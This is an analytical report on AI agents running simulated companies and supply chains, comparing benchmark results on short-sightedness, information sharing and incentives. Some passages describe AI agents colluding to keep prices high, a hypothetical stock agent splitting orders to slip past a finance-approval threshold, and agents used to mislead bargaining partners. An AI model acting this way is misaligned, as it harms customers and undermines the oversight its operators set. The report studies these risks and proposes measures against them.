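To estimate the effects, Terry built a model of the whole economy and fitted it to the data. In the model, pressure to meet targets lowers growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year and people's welfare by the equivalent of about 1% of their consumption. But it also raises the value of the average company by about 1%, because managers like large research budgets for their own sake and would overspend without the pressure. The gain for companies depends heavily on that assumption. Society loses because other firms would have learned from the research. If Terry is right, shareholders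 have little reason to remove the pressure, even though it is bad for the economy.

Other researchers doubt that investors are short-sighted. *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons* sets out the basic argument that a shareholder who plans to sell next month still gains from a modern factory, because the share price rises as soon as the market learns that the company will build it. In support of this, McConnell and Muscarella found in 1985 that share prices outside the oil industry tended to rise when companies announced more investment. Stein replied that this doesn't show that managers invest enough, because if they reject all but the very best projects, each one they announce is especially good news. Some spending is also invisible to investors, so they can't reward it.

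It is also unclear whether the problem has grown. *Are US Firms and Markets Becoming more short term oriented* reports surveys in which companies demanded higher returns from new projects than their cost of capital justified, as Stein's model predicts. The evidence against an increase includes high share prices relative to earnings, which suggest that investors are paying for profits many years away, and record spending on research. But even record spending can be too low if opportunities have grown faster.

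Measures of short-termism don't settle the dispute, because they are indirect. *Short Termism*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists those the consultancy McKinsey uses. They include how much a company invests relative to the wear on its equipment and how often it beats its earnings target by less than two cents. A company with few good projects would score badly on investment even if its managers were thinking decades ahead.

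### Which kind an AI agent could share

Stein's manager and a typical beer game player both end up with avoidable costs later, but they need different remedies. The manager makes a cut knowing what it will cost next year, so a rule against selling shares early would change the decision, but a better forecast would not. The beer game player incurs costs by forgetting goods on order, even when the experimenters pay for the team's result, so a better incentive is unlikely to help much.

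An AI agent owns no shares and has no career to protect, so it has no reason of its own to behave like Stein's manager, but its instructions could give it one. An agent told to maximise this quarter's profit should skip maintenance that pays off next quarter, and the fault then lies with the target. Training could have the same effect if it rewarded only quick results. A company could also end up with short-sighted agents if it replaced any agent that had a bad quarter, because the agents it kept would be those that cut spending the most. Managers often cut research before an earnings announcement, and an agent might copy that habit from its training text.

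An AI agent can fail to account for delays without any of these routes being involved. Joo and colleagues have already found direct evidence of this in the beer game, where all four recent models they tested gave too little weight to goods on order, even though the models were told to minimise the whole supply chain's cost.

A maintenance decision could help show whether an agent is short-sighted because of its target or because it has trouble accounting for delayed costs. Suppose skipping a service saves $10,000 this quarter and leads to $30,000 of repairs in the next. An agent that skips the service only when told that nothing but this quarter's profit counts is following its target. Now suppose the goal is profit over the whole year. An agent that does the service when told the repair cost, but skips it when it has to work out that cost from the machine's failure rate, probably has trouble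 accounting for delayed costs.

A tester could check for copied habits by adapting the survey question about the project that returns 16%. The tester would tell the agent to maximise the cash the company earns over ten years, state that missing the analysts' forecast has no effect on that cash, and change the figures in case the agent knows the survey. The forecast should then make no difference to the decision. If the agent still rejects the project more often when it would make the company miss the forecast, the agent is probably copying managers who had a reason to care about the forecast.

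## Testing AI agents that run a simulated company

Asking an agent about a single project shows how it weighs one delayed cost, but in a company each decision changes the situation the manager faces in the next one. Several research groups have therefore put one AI agent in charge of a whole simulated company. The agent controls everything, including prices and research, and is scored on the whole company's results, so it cannot gain by pushing costs onto another department. If the company does badly, that kind of self-interest cannot be the reason. The remaining explanations are limited information, short-sightedness and mistakes, which are hard to tell apart.

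### What such a test needs

The simulated company must have investments that cost money now and pay off much later. Otherwise a short-sighted agent and a patient one would make the same choices. Vending-Bench, in which an agent runs a vending-machine business, is weak on this point. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) notes that an agent that sets a wrong price in Vending-Bench sees sales drop the next day. *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) reports that in the second version of Vending-Bench, Claude Fable 5 turned $500 into about $5,700 on average over 365 days. Its balance grew fairly steadily once it had found good suppliers and products.

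Feedback also has to arrive after the agent has made other decisions, so that the agent has to work out which decision caused the result.

Testers should score the agent at the end of a long run, and what the score counts affects the best strategy. If it counts only cash, customers are worth nothing on the last day, so a good player stops investing well before then, which would be short-sighted in a real company. Testers can avoid this by hiding the end date, as Sterman did, or by adding the value of the remaining business to the score.

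### Running a software company for 500 days

In CEO-Bench, the agent runs a fictional subscription-software company for 500 simulated days. It starts with $1 million and no customers, and its score is the cash it has at the end. If cash falls below zero, the company is bankrupt and the run stops.

The agent works by writing and running computer code. It can set prices, buy advertising, fund research, add computing capacity, negotiate with large customers and search a database of the company's records. There are 26 groups of customers, and a customer subscribes if the product is good enough for its price. The agent never sees how satisfied customers are and must infer this from cancellations, complaints and social media posts. Research takes days or weeks, customers pay monthly, and rival products keep raising the quality that customers expect. At the start of each simulated week, the program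 clears the agent's history, leaving only its instructions and a file of notes that the agent can edit.

Chen and colleagues tested 16 models at their highest reasoning effort, with three runs each.

| Model | Final cash in its best run | Runs that ended in bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million | 1 of 3 |
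| Qwen 3.7 Max | $365,000 | 0 of 3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GLM 5.2, Kimi K2.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 | $33,000 to $75,000 | 9 of 24 |
| GLM 5.1, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | 0 | 12 of 12 |
| Simple fixed rule | $15.8 million | – |

More than half of the 48 runs ended in bankruptcy, and only three models finished any run with more money than they started with. An erratic model's best run overstates how well it usually performs. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's other two runs ended in bankruptcy around day 190, although all three used the same random seed.

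No model did as well as the fixed rule, which sells to one customer group at fixed prices. It spends $6,000 a day on improving the product for that group and, from day 20, $750 a day on advertising, and it stops both only if cash falls to $100,000. With no revenue, the company would reach that point in about four months. The rule therefore allows a long time for the spending to produce revenue, but it also had two advantages over the agents. Chen and colleagues picked it from 24 versions after testing them all on the random seed the agents faced, so an untuned rule might have done much worse. It also takes the best advertising channel from the simulator's settings, while the agents could only estimate the best channel from customer records.

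(The theoretical maximum is far higher. Chen and colleagues put it at roughly $2.2 billion, but nobody has shown a strategy that gets there.)

### The decisions that separated good runs from bad

Claude Fable 5's best run looked bad at first because its cash fell to about $626,000 by day 30 while it paid for advertising, product development and capacity. An agent that judged its strategy by the bank balance would have cut spending then. Claude Opus 4.7 did something similar. Its notes show that it repeatedly chose to spend less, wait and protect its cash, and it finished its best run with $71,000. Fable 5 was still changing its plans late in the run.

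The better models also chose investments with longer-lasting benefits. Rivals quickly copy general improvements to the product but take longer to copy improvements aimed at a particular customer group. Fable 5 put 88% of its development budget into these targeted improvements, compared with 51% for Opus 4.8, 25% for Qwen 3.7 Max and 11% for Grok 4.20.

Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 were also better at finding hidden information. Each customer group responds best to one advertising channel, and an agent that guessed would put 20% of its advertising spending there. Those two models put more than that into the best channel, while Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.20 put less. They also made much smaller errors than the other three when Chen and colleagues asked all five to forecast their cash four weeks ahead. These comparisons cover only a few models, so they can't show which skill mattered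 most.

GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to judge. It let its customer base shrink to zero by day 420, which would be disastrous for a real company, but only the final cash counted in the simulation. Fable 5 still had about 7,000 customers on day 469, yet its own central forecast was that its cash would rise by only about $16,000 by the end. Sol may therefore have lost little by winding down early.

Chen and colleagues also ran a 50-day version in which they told agents to maximise cash over that period. Every model finished below its starting balance, and the researchers conclude that most models are also weak at reaching short-term goals. But investments that take months to pay off are a bad idea in a 50-day game, so the best strategy may have been to spend almost nothing. If so, an agent that kept investing was looking too far ahead. A 50-day score for a company that does nothing would show whether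 a profit was possible.

The program used to run the model also made a large difference. Fable 5 did worse in Claude Code than in the researchers' own simple program, and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse in Codex. Both models took fewer steps per simulated day in these coding tools. A bad result may therefore be partly due to the set-up.

### Raising money before a downturn

In *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?*, Han, Qian and colleagues (2026) put an agent in charge of a consumer lending company's finances for 132 months. In their test, EnterpriseArena, the company starts with $15 million. Each month the agent must choose between updating the accounts, trying to raise money and doing nothing. Money from lenders or investors takes one to six months to arrive, so an agent that waits for a crisis may be too late. The economy worsens after about month 40.

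Only 16% of the AI runs survived to the end, and five of the 11 models never survived. The best model, the small Qwen3.5-9B, survived in 80% of its runs and scored $78.8 million on average. A much larger model from the same family, Qwen3.5-397B, survived in 20%. Two finance professionals, with more than 8 and 14 years' experience, both survived and averaged $152.2 million. They built up more than $150 million in cash during the first 20 months, while most AI agents entered the downturn with little more cash than they started with.

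The comparison favours the professionals in two ways. Two experts with the same amounts of experience as the professionals had checked the simulator's figures, and if these were the same people, they already knew how it worked. The score also rewards raising money for its own sake. It is remaining cash plus five times the last year's revenue, minus $5,000 for each request for information. Money from selling shares counts in full, with no deduction for the stake that existing owners give up. Cash made up about 90% of the professionals' score, and they had raised $131 million by selling shares. A finance chief who avoided selling shares would have scored badly even if the company had thrived.

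Survival is a fairer measure than the score, because a company that runs out of cash has failed no matter what the score counts. The professionals were clearly better at keeping their companies running, although there were only two of them.

### Whether the gap to people has closed

People also did much better than AI agents in *MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026), a simulated online shop with real product data from the Chinese wholesale site 1688. Each player got 2,000 yuan in cash, a 1,000-yuan deposit and room for 50 products. The shop pays its supplier as soon as a customer orders but receives the customer's money only after delivery. Refunds and bad reviews arrive even later. Eight models ran the shop for 365 simulated days, three times each in two agent programs. ReAct is minimal, while Hermes adds tools for planning, memory and writing code.

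| Player | Average final net assets (yuan) | Average number of actions and queries |
|---|---|---|
| People | 217,610 | 8,311 |
| Qwen3.7-Max in Hermes | 59,460 | 1,366 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Hermes | 52,930 | 4,831 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in ReAct | 40,890 | 7,257 |
| Simple rule | 24,480 | 3,236 |

The best AI result was 27% of the human average, although the three people had never run an online shop. The people worked harder than most of the agents, but effort doesn't explain the whole gap, because GPT-5.6 Sol in ReAct was nearly as active as they were and earned less than a fifth as much. The people also started with cheap products, moved into more expensive ones once they had cash, and went back to cheaper ones when the expensive ones sold poorly.

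In MerchantBench, ten of the 16 combinations of model and program beat the simple rule, whereas none did in CEO-Bench. The MerchantBench rule only fills empty slots with products from the daily market report, and it had none of the CEO-Bench rule's advantages. A finding that agents did worse than a simple rule therefore means little until we know how the researchers chose the rule.

The gap between agents and people remained in both tests with human players, but neither test included the strongest recent models. EnterpriseArena tested models up to GPT-5.4, and MerchantBench tested models up to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8. Progress from one model to the next can be fast: in CEO-Bench, Fable 5's best run ended with five times as much cash as Opus 4.8's, which ended with 34 times as much as Opus 4.7's. GPT-6.2 Sol, which Joo and colleagues tested in the beer game, is newer than any of these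 models. CEO-Bench and YC-Bench compare agents only with simple rules, so their scores can't show how close the newest models are to people.

It is also uncertain how well these results carry over to real businesses. CEO-Bench reduces the product to a single quality figure and leaves out legal compliance, security and fundraising. Han and colleagues warn against treating a strong score in their simulator as evidence that an agent is ready to manage real money.

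### Mistakes that look like short-sightedness

An agent may take a small gain now over a larger one later because it is short-sighted, or because it forgot a fact, did a sum wrong or lost track of its plan. Evaluators can sometimes identify the cause from the record of a run, but not from the final score.

In one MerchantBench run, Qwen3.7-Max stopped filling empty slots in its shop on day 282 because it had misremembered the end date as day 285. Stopping would have been sensible with three days left, so this was a memory error, although it could look like indifference to future sales. The agent corrected the mistake only after day 285 had passed.

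GPT-5.4 made a similar mistake in EnterpriseArena, where it did nothing in 99% of months. In month 58 of one run, it could have checked the company's cash balance but instead used the previous month's figure, writing that cash was "healthy at $6.3M". The company had about $550,000 left and ran out the next month.

**Arithmetic and valuation.** In *SidConArena* (Feng, Chen and He, 2026), agents traded resources in a version of the board game *Sidereal Confluence*. GPT-4o mini gave away three units of Industry, worth 3 in total, for one Ship worth 1, and described the deal as highly favourable. Its only reason was that it got a Ship. It did not mention that players use Ships to bid for long-lasting assets, which can justify giving up extra resources for one. Feng and colleagues think models overvalue Ships because the word suggests something scarce and important.

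In YC-Bench, an agent runs a small firm that takes on contracts with deadlines. The agent can see how much work each contract needs and how much each employee does in an hour, so it can work out by division whether a team will finish on time. Even so, for most models, a substantial share of failed contracts came from assigning too few people or the wrong ones.

In turn 7 of a YC-Bench run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote itself the correct formula for this and a rule to take one contract at a time. In turn 8 it accepted four contracts without inspecting any of them. He and colleagues describe this as a gap between reasoning and execution. But their instructions told agents to run several contracts at once when possible, so Sonnet may also have gone back to following those instructions.

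MerchantBench provides a clearer case. Kimi K2.6 concluded on day 104 that its shop could not recover, although it still had useful options. It then did nothing in 355 of the remaining 523 periods in which it could act.

**False beliefs.** Claude Opus 4.8 wrongly concluded that removing weak products from its MerchantBench shop would send more customers to the rest, although demand for each product is independent in the simulator. The shop shrank from 47 products on day 54 to 3 on day 322. The agent was trying to increase later sales and remembered its theory well, but it didn't drop the theory as contrary evidence came in.

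The most direct example of short-sightedness is from SidConArena. In a run that Feng and colleagues present as typical, the agent saved its resources and kept a balanced stock every turn. Each decision looked reasonable, but the agent never bought productive assets early, when there was still time to benefit from them, and it had little to turn into points at the end. Feng and colleagues don't count how often this happened, and we can't tell whether the agent knew what the assets would have produced.

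The same doubt applies to Opus 4.7's caution in CEO-Bench and to a common pattern in YC-Bench. In YC-Bench, firms build trust by working repeatedly for the same client, and at full trust each contract takes half as much work. The best models concentrated on one or two clients early, but most spread their work across clients and never got much benefit. That could be short-sightedness, but about a third of the clients are dishonest and set contracts that are almost impossible to finish, often for attractive fees. A model that had been cheated might have had trouble telling which clients were worth sticking with.

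### When investing less is the right choice

Low investment isn't proof of short-sightedness either. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) simulates a freelance market in which each agent chooses in every round between bidding for work and training. Training earns nothing that round, but closes a tenth of the gap between the agent's skill and the maximum. An agent with a skill of 0.5 would rise to 0.55, and one with 0.9 only to 0.91. The results are averages over ten runs of 100 rounds each.

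| Agent | Share of rounds spent training | Total earnings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.9% | $727 |
| GPT-5 | 1.9% | $703 |
| GLM-4.5 | 5.6% | $649 |
| Qwen3-235B | 10.9% | $587 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.0% | $494 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 6.0% | $458 |
| Kimi K2 | 12.0% | $443 |
| Fixed rule that specialises | 20.8% | $375 |
| Fixed rule that bids for the best-paid jobs | 11.1% | $284 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | $212 |

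The two highest earners hardly trained at all, so anyone who treated training as a sign of foresight would have ranked them near the bottom. But the table doesn't show that training was a waste, because GPT-OSS-120B won most of its jobs by bidding very low, and Llama 4 Maverick, which never trained, earned the least.

Agents also trained more when the market's rules tied pay to the quality of their work, and less when the rules let them see the previous round's winning bids. An agent that trains little may therefore be responding correctly to a market that doesn't reward skill. A tester could check whether a model trains too little by making it train in 0%, 5%, 10% and 20% of rounds, and comparing its earnings at each level with its earnings when it chooses how often to train.

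### Measuring how far ahead an agent looks

A whole-company simulation shows that something is going wrong, and a small follow-up test can show whether the cause is a short horizon. Suppose an investment costs $c$ now and, after a delay of $d$ weeks, earns $g$ a week until the end. With $T$ weeks left, it is worth making if

$$g\,(T-d)>c$$

For example, take a cost of $10,000, a delay of 4 weeks and 50 weeks left. There are 46 weekly payments, so the company should invest if each is more than about $217. The tester offers the investment many times with different payments and notes the lowest one that the agent accepts. An agent that holds out for $1,000 a week is behaving as if only the first ten payments counted, which means that it looks about 14 weeks ahead instead of 50. In general, if $g^*$ is the lowest payment it accepts, its horizon is

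$$H=d+\frac{c}{g^*}$$

The company should have plenty of cash and the payments should be certain, because it can be sensible to refuse a risky investment when bankruptcy is close.

The tester then rules out other explanations one at a time. To rule out forgetting, the tester repeats the end date and current cash balance in the message. To rule out arithmetic errors, the tester states the total that the investment will earn. To rule out failure to follow an earlier plan, the tester asks about each investment in a fresh conversation. If the agent starts to accept $217 a week once the message states the total, it was miscalculating that total. If it still demands $1,000 after all three changes, and its instructions ask for the most cash at the end, it is short-sighted.

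## Deciding what information agents should share

If agents do badly because each sees only its own part of the organisation, showing them more may help, and a program can easily add a few figures to every agent's message. But experiments with AI agents have given conflicting results about which figures help, and some data may make matters worse.

### Showing every stage the others' stock

Jiang and colleagues added eight numbers to each agent's message, the stock and backlog of all four stages. Only the retailer still saw what customers bought. These are the results for uniform teams, without shared data and then with it:

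| Model at all four stages | Total chain cost | Change | Mean order variance | Change | Change in median variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 751 → 585 | −22% | 39.4 → 20.2 | −49% | −41% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 487 → 407 | −16% | 29.4 → 17.7 | −40% | −23% |
| GPT-4.1 | 642 → 586 | −9% | 58.5 → 40.4 | −31% | −10% |
| GPT-5 | 567 → 412 | −27% | 31.4 → 13.7 | −56% | −14% |

Variance fell more than cost partly because it is based on the square of each swing. If every swing shrinks by a third, the variance falls by 56%, but the cost of the swings falls by only about a third because a stage pays for stock and backlog by the case. Some costs also do not depend on swings, such as the cost of the starting stock and of the spare stock a stage needs when demand is random.

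A few very erratic cases also raise the mean variance. Sharing information cut GPT-5's mean variance by 56% but its median variance by only 14%, so sharing helped GPT-5 mostly by preventing extreme swings. A company that worries about occasional disasters may value that more than the average saving.

Switching to a better model cut costs more than sharing data did. DeepSeek-V3 with shared data still cost more than DeepSeek-R1 without it (585 against 487), and GPT-4.1 with shared data cost slightly more than GPT-5 without it (586 against 567). Teams with both the better model and shared data had the lowest costs.

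### Showing every stage what customers buy

Long and colleagues used a central "orchestrator", an agent that sees the whole chain and passes on selected data but places no orders. In one version, it told every stage the current week's customer demand. The last column below gives a rough estimate of how large a change must be before chance is an unlikely explanation, assuming 30 games per version. The estimate uses the study's reported 13% spread between games for GPT-4o mini, and the spread in the 25-week games for the other three models.

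| Model at all four stages | Cost over 20 weeks | Change | Change needed to rule out chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 7,093 → 4,383 | −38% | 7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 2,080 → 1,559 | −25% | 26% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2,142 → 1,765 | −18% | 23% |
| Qwen | 728 → 678 | −7% | 13% |

(The study's text calls the last model Qwen-3 4B, but its cost table calls it Qwen2.5 3B.)

Only GPT-4o mini's saving is clearly too large to be due to chance. The other three savings are uncertain on their own, but it is encouraging that all four costs fell.

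In another version, the orchestrator sent five weeks of demand history and an analysis of its volatility. GPT-4o mini's costs fell by 69%, from more than twice the student teams' average to 2,171, a third below it. The more advanced models did worse with the history than with current demand alone. Long and colleagues also report that stock and supply-line data helped little and often made the bullwhip effect worse. They give no figures for either finding, so it is unclear whether the advanced models still did better with the history than with no shared data.

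The value of sharing information also depends on what else the company has done. Once agents had a spending cap, sharing customer demand with them lowered costs by less than 1% for GPT-5 mini, from 1,608 to 1,596, but by 14% for Llama 4 Maverick.

### Why the results conflict

The different demand patterns probably explain part of the conflict. When demand rises once and stays up, as in Long and colleagues' game, a factory that sees customers buying 8 cases every week can tell that an order for 20 is a temporary surge. When demand is random, as in Jiang and colleagues' game, this week's purchases don't help predict next week's, and knowing which stage is about to run out is more useful.

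That explains why different data helped in each game, but not why stock data would do harm. One possibility is that several stages run short of stock at once after a lasting rise in demand, and an agent that sees all their backlogs mistakes them for a crisis and orders even more.

The agents in the two studies may also have shared different information. Long and colleagues mention "inventory position" and "pipeline inventory" without specifying whose, and their printed message has a slot for pipeline data. If those data described each agent's own supply line, the result shows that agents used their own figures badly and has little to do with sharing.

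A model's strength doesn't predict how much it will gain from shared information. Long and colleagues suggest that extra information distracts advanced models, but in Jiang and colleagues' results, sharing saved GPT-5 27% and GPT-4.1 only 9%. Of the two DeepSeek models, the reasoning model saved less than the weaker one, but it also had less waste to remove. Kirshner found that sharing had no significant effect on the variance of GPT-4's orders.

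The amount of text is probably not the cause, since five weeks of demand is only five numbers. The content of the analysis may matter more, because an agent told that demand is volatile has a reason to keep extra stock, even though demand changes only once in this game.

Finally, the shared data in Jiang and colleagues' experiment came with a request to decide in the interest of the whole chain. Some of the saving may come from that request. If so, sharing stock data saves less than their table suggests, and the two studies' results differ less than they appear to. The request and the demand pattern are the best available explanations because both are documented differences between the experiments, whereas the distraction theory rests on results reported without figures.

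### When the agents' attitude to risk matters

*LLMs for Supply Chain Management* tested whether the benefit of sharing information depends on how cautious the agents are. Agents were instructed to be risk-averse, risk-neutral or risk-seeking. Customers bought between 0 and 8 cases in each of 24 periods. With sharing, each stage saw its own supplier's stock, backlog and lead time, but not those of any other stage. The table shows the variance of orders divided by the variance of customer demand, without sharing and then with it.

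| Stage | Risk-averse | Risk-neutral | Risk-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 6.1 → 4.8 | 0.9 → 0.8 | 1.5 → 2.4 |
| Wholesaler | 74 → 19 | 4.8 → 0.8 | 6.1 → 9.3 |
| Distributor | 2,389 → 37 | 13.8 → 4.5 | 20.4 → 19.9 |
| Manufacturer | 54,216 → 378 | 109 → 6.3 | 246 → 112 |

The manufacturer has no supplier in the game, so it received no new data. Its orders became steadier because the orders reaching it did.

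Among risk-seeking agents, the retailer's and wholesaler's orders varied more with information sharing. Their instructions were to keep stock low, order more often and keep adjusting their strategy, so they may have reacted to every new figure. But the study doesn't report how many games it ran, and in Amar's experiment a simple rerun changed one company's ratio 17-fold, so a rise from 1.5 to 2.4 could easily be chance. The 144-fold fall at the risk-averse manufacturer is less likely to be chance.

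Changing the instruction would have helped the cautious agents more than sharing data did. The risk-averse manufacturer's ratio was still 378 with shared data, while the risk-neutral manufacturer's was 109 without it.

One printed round with risk-averse agents shows how knowing about a supplier's backlog can increase orders. Customers had just bought 2 cases, but the retailer ordered 12 and gave its supplier's backlog of 36 as a reason. The wholesaler then ordered 60, the distributor 112 and the manufacturer 256.

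### Agreeing on a plan

Stock figures show a supplier what has already happened, but it also needs to know what its customer will do next. For example, a wholesaler might order 20 cases, its usual 8 plus 12 to end a shortage. If it also tells the distributor that next week's order will be for 8 again, the distributor doesn't have to guess whether the larger orders will continue.

Companies often must coordinate decisions about stock levels and delivery times, and have traditionally relied on people to reach a consensus and avoid problems such as the bullwhip effect. Some of these routine discussions take a lot of time and money. In *Agentic LLMs in the Supply Chain*, Jannelli, Schöpf and colleagues (2024) explored whether language models could reach such agreements automatically.

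An announced plan helps only if the agent keeps to it. A tester can let agents announce next week's order, check how often they place the order they announced, and see whether the supply chain's total cost falls.

A sound plan can also fail in execution. In *The Collaboration Paradox* (Dhar, 2025), a manufacturer, a supplier and a retailer coordinate through vendor-managed inventory, in which the supplying firm decides when to restock its customer. In an early version, the collaborating agents hoarded stock, and customers got worse service than under a fixed order-up-to policy. Service recovered once the manufacturer sent stock on to the retailer in advance. Ordinary code produced part of the agents' output, so the result is a warning about system design but only weak evidence of how language models behave.

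### Sharing between separate companies

Departments of one company can usually share data freely, but separate companies may refuse to. They may not need full transparency, though. *LLM-based Agents in Supply Chain Games* found that sharing among only some of the firms could bring comparable benefits.

Companies may also lie. *Talking terms*, a study of bargaining between suppliers and retailers, found that supplier agents given falsely high costs could get better results for the supplier, while retailers did worse and the supply chain became less efficient. A supplier could therefore profit by misleading its own agent, so partners should check shared figures against something harder to fake, such as delivery records.

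A bigger danger is that the companies all tell each other the truth and use it against their customers. In an output game in *LLMs for Supply Chain Management*, two rival suppliers with no production costs each decide how much to make, and the price is 100 minus their total output. If each does what is best for itself given the other's choice, both make about 33 units, the price is about 33 and each earns 1,111. If they agree to make only 25 each, the price rises to 50 and each earns 1,250. Together the suppliers gain 278, while their customers lose 972 through higher prices and goods they no longer buy.

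The agents could not communicate, and over ten rounds their output moved towards the competitive level. This is only mildly reassuring. In a published round of a three-firm version, one agent calculated the competitive output from the textbook formula, and in the study's pricing game the message included the competitive price. Dhar also cites earlier research in which AI agents learned to keep prices above the competitive level without being told to.

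A channel between competitors' agents makes collusion easier. Suppose two competing retailers buy from the same distributor, and the distributor's agent shows each retailer's planned orders to both. This helps the distributor prepare its deliveries, but it also lets each retailer see when its rival plans to sell less, so the two can collude by cutting back together and raising prices. Whether sharing the data is harmful therefore depends on who receives it and how they use it. A safer design sends each retailer's plans only to the distributor and keeps prices and profit margins out of the channel. Which exchanges are legal depends on local competition law.

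Total chain cost can't reveal this kind of harm, because it leaves out what customers pay. The beer game can't either, since it has no prices and its customers always buy the same amount. A tester can use the output game instead, with and without a channel between the rivals, and calculate

$$K=\frac{p-p_c}{p_m-p_c}$$

Here $p$ is the average price in the later rounds, $p_c$ is the competitive price (33.3) and $p_m$ is the price under full collusion (50). An average price of 45 gives a $K$ of 0.7, which means the price is 70% of the way from the competitive level to full collusion. If $K$ is near 0 without the channel and 0.7 with it, the channel is enabling collusion, even if no message mentions an agreement.

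### Choosing and testing what to share

1. Check that each agent sees all of its own data, including everything it has on order. Otherwise, shared data may only make up for a gap in the agent's own message.

2. Estimate what the data is worth by giving it to a fixed rule. For example, let order-up-to policies forecast from customer demand instead of from the orders they receive, and play thousands of games. Use the company's real demand pattern. If the rule saves almost nothing, an agent probably has little to gain from the data either, unless it is making mistakes that the rule avoids.

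3. Add one item at a time, starting with current customer demand if demand shifts for good, or the stock of the stages below if it only fluctuates. Vary the data and the instruction independently, as in the four-way test for self-interest. An extra version with out-of-date figures in the same format shows whether the agents are using the numbers at all.

4. Play enough games. For a model whose costs vary as much as GPT-5 mini's, detecting an 18% saving takes about 100 games per version.

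5. Keep an item only if it lowers total chain cost and doesn't make the worst games worse. Steadier orders alone are not enough. Repeat the test whenever the company changes its model.

6. If any of the agents belong to competing companies, measure $K$ before opening the channel, and keep a record of every message afterwards.

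## Changing what agents are rewarded for and allowed to do

Extra data helps an agent that has the right goal but too little information, while an agent with the wrong goal may use the data to pursue that goal more effectively. A company can deal with a wrong goal by rewriting the agent's instructions, limiting what the agent may do, or training the model that makes the decisions. New instructions take almost no effort to try and a limit takes a few lines of code, but training requires access to the model's parameters and a simulator where the model can practise.

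### Targets that work against each other

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical retailer that gives two AI agents conflicting targets. A stock agent must keep products available for customers' orders, and a cash agent must minimise the money tied up in unsold goods. When one product occasionally sells out, the stock agent starts keeping three months of spare stock, and the cash agent responds by delaying the orders. The stock agent then marks every order as critical. The cash agent starts requiring the finance chief's approval for orders above $10,000, so the stock agent splits its large orders into purchases of $9,999.

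Both agents meet their targets, but the retailer loses its bulk discounts, and its shelves are empty or overfull depending on which agent is winning.

Nobody has run this as an experiment, so it doesn't show how often such contests happen. But an example with invented numbers shows the flaw in the targets. Suppose an extra month's stock costs $400 in storage and interest. The company should buy it if it prevents $1,000 of lost profit, but not if it prevents only $100. The stock agent would buy it in both cases and the cash agent in neither, because neither target compares the cost with the benefit. A better model would make this worse, since the stock agent would find more ways around the cash agent. Telling both agents to maximise profit after storage and interest would remove the conflict.

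The approval rule applies to each order separately, so the stock agent can avoid it by splitting orders. A limit on total monthly purchases would count the split orders together.

But a shared target isn't always enough. In another of Reid and colleagues' hypothetical cases, a forecasting agent predicts a 300% surge in demand for retro games consoles. One agent orders enough consoles to meet that demand at the current price, while another raises the price by 250%, and the consoles don't sell. Both agents could have been trying to maximise the company's profit, but they also needed to know each other's plans.

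### Rewording the goal

A much smaller change to the instructions can also matter. Long and colleagues asked for the lowest "weighted average" of the two costs instead of the lowest total. The table shows how this change and a spending cap, tested separately, affected total chain cost over 20 weeks.

| Model at all four stages | No change | Reworded goal | Spending cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 7,093 | 3,956 (−44%) | 4,351 (−39%) |
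| GPT-4.1 mini | 7,093 | 4,734 (−33%) | – |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 2,080 | 1,758 (−15%) | 1,235 (−41%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 2,142 | 2,620 (+22%) | 1,608 (−25%) |
| Qwen | 728 | 1,236 (+70%) | 708 (−3%) |

The study's text calls the effect on more advanced models negligible, but its own figures show that the new wording made Qwen's chain 70% more expensive. That is far more than run-to-run variation would explain. The 22% rise for GPT-5 mini is close to what chance could produce, and so is the 15% fall for Llama 4 Maverick. (GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini have exactly the same starting cost, which may be a copying error, so the 33% saving for GPT-4.1 mini is less certain than the 44% for GPT-4o mini.)

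Long and colleagues don't explain why the effects differ. The new wording may have helped the weaker models by making it explicit that they had to balance two costs, which stronger models could already work out from the list of charges. It may also have confused some models, because "weighted average" leaves the weights unspecified. Because a sentence that nearly halves one model's costs can raise another's, a company should retest its instructions whenever it changes models.

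### Charging a stage for the costs it causes

A company can also keep each agent's goal as minimising its own costs, but change which costs count as its own. *The Stationary Beer Game* (Chen and Samroengraja, 1998) shows how to do this in a version of the game where every player knows that customers buy 50 kegs per period on average, with a standard deviation of 20.

In their game, the chain pays for backlog only at the retail store. If each stage paid its actual costs, a selfish warehouse would keep no stock, because it would pay for every keg it held and nothing for late deliveries. The charging scheme therefore gives each stage a different set of costs.

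| Stage | Actual holding cost | Actual backlog cost | Charged for holding | Charged for backlog | Best target for the chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail store | $1.00 | $10.00 | $0.25 | $10.70 | 280 |
| Warehouse | $0.75 | 0 | $0.25 | $0.70 | 225 |
| Distribution centre | $0.50 | 0 | $0.25 | $0.40 | 214 |
| Factory | $0.25 | 0 | $0.25 | $0.30 | 153 |

The scheme also bases each stage's charges on its "accounting inventory", which is the stock the stage would have if its supplier had always delivered in full. Suppose the store has no beer and is due 60 kegs, but the warehouse has only 40 to send. Customers then ask for 50. The store owes them 10 kegs, but its accounting inventory is 10 kegs in stock, so it pays $2.50. The warehouse pays $14 for being 20 kegs short. The stage that caused the shortage therefore pays for it, and the store has no reason to hoard beer as protection against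 an unreliable supplier.

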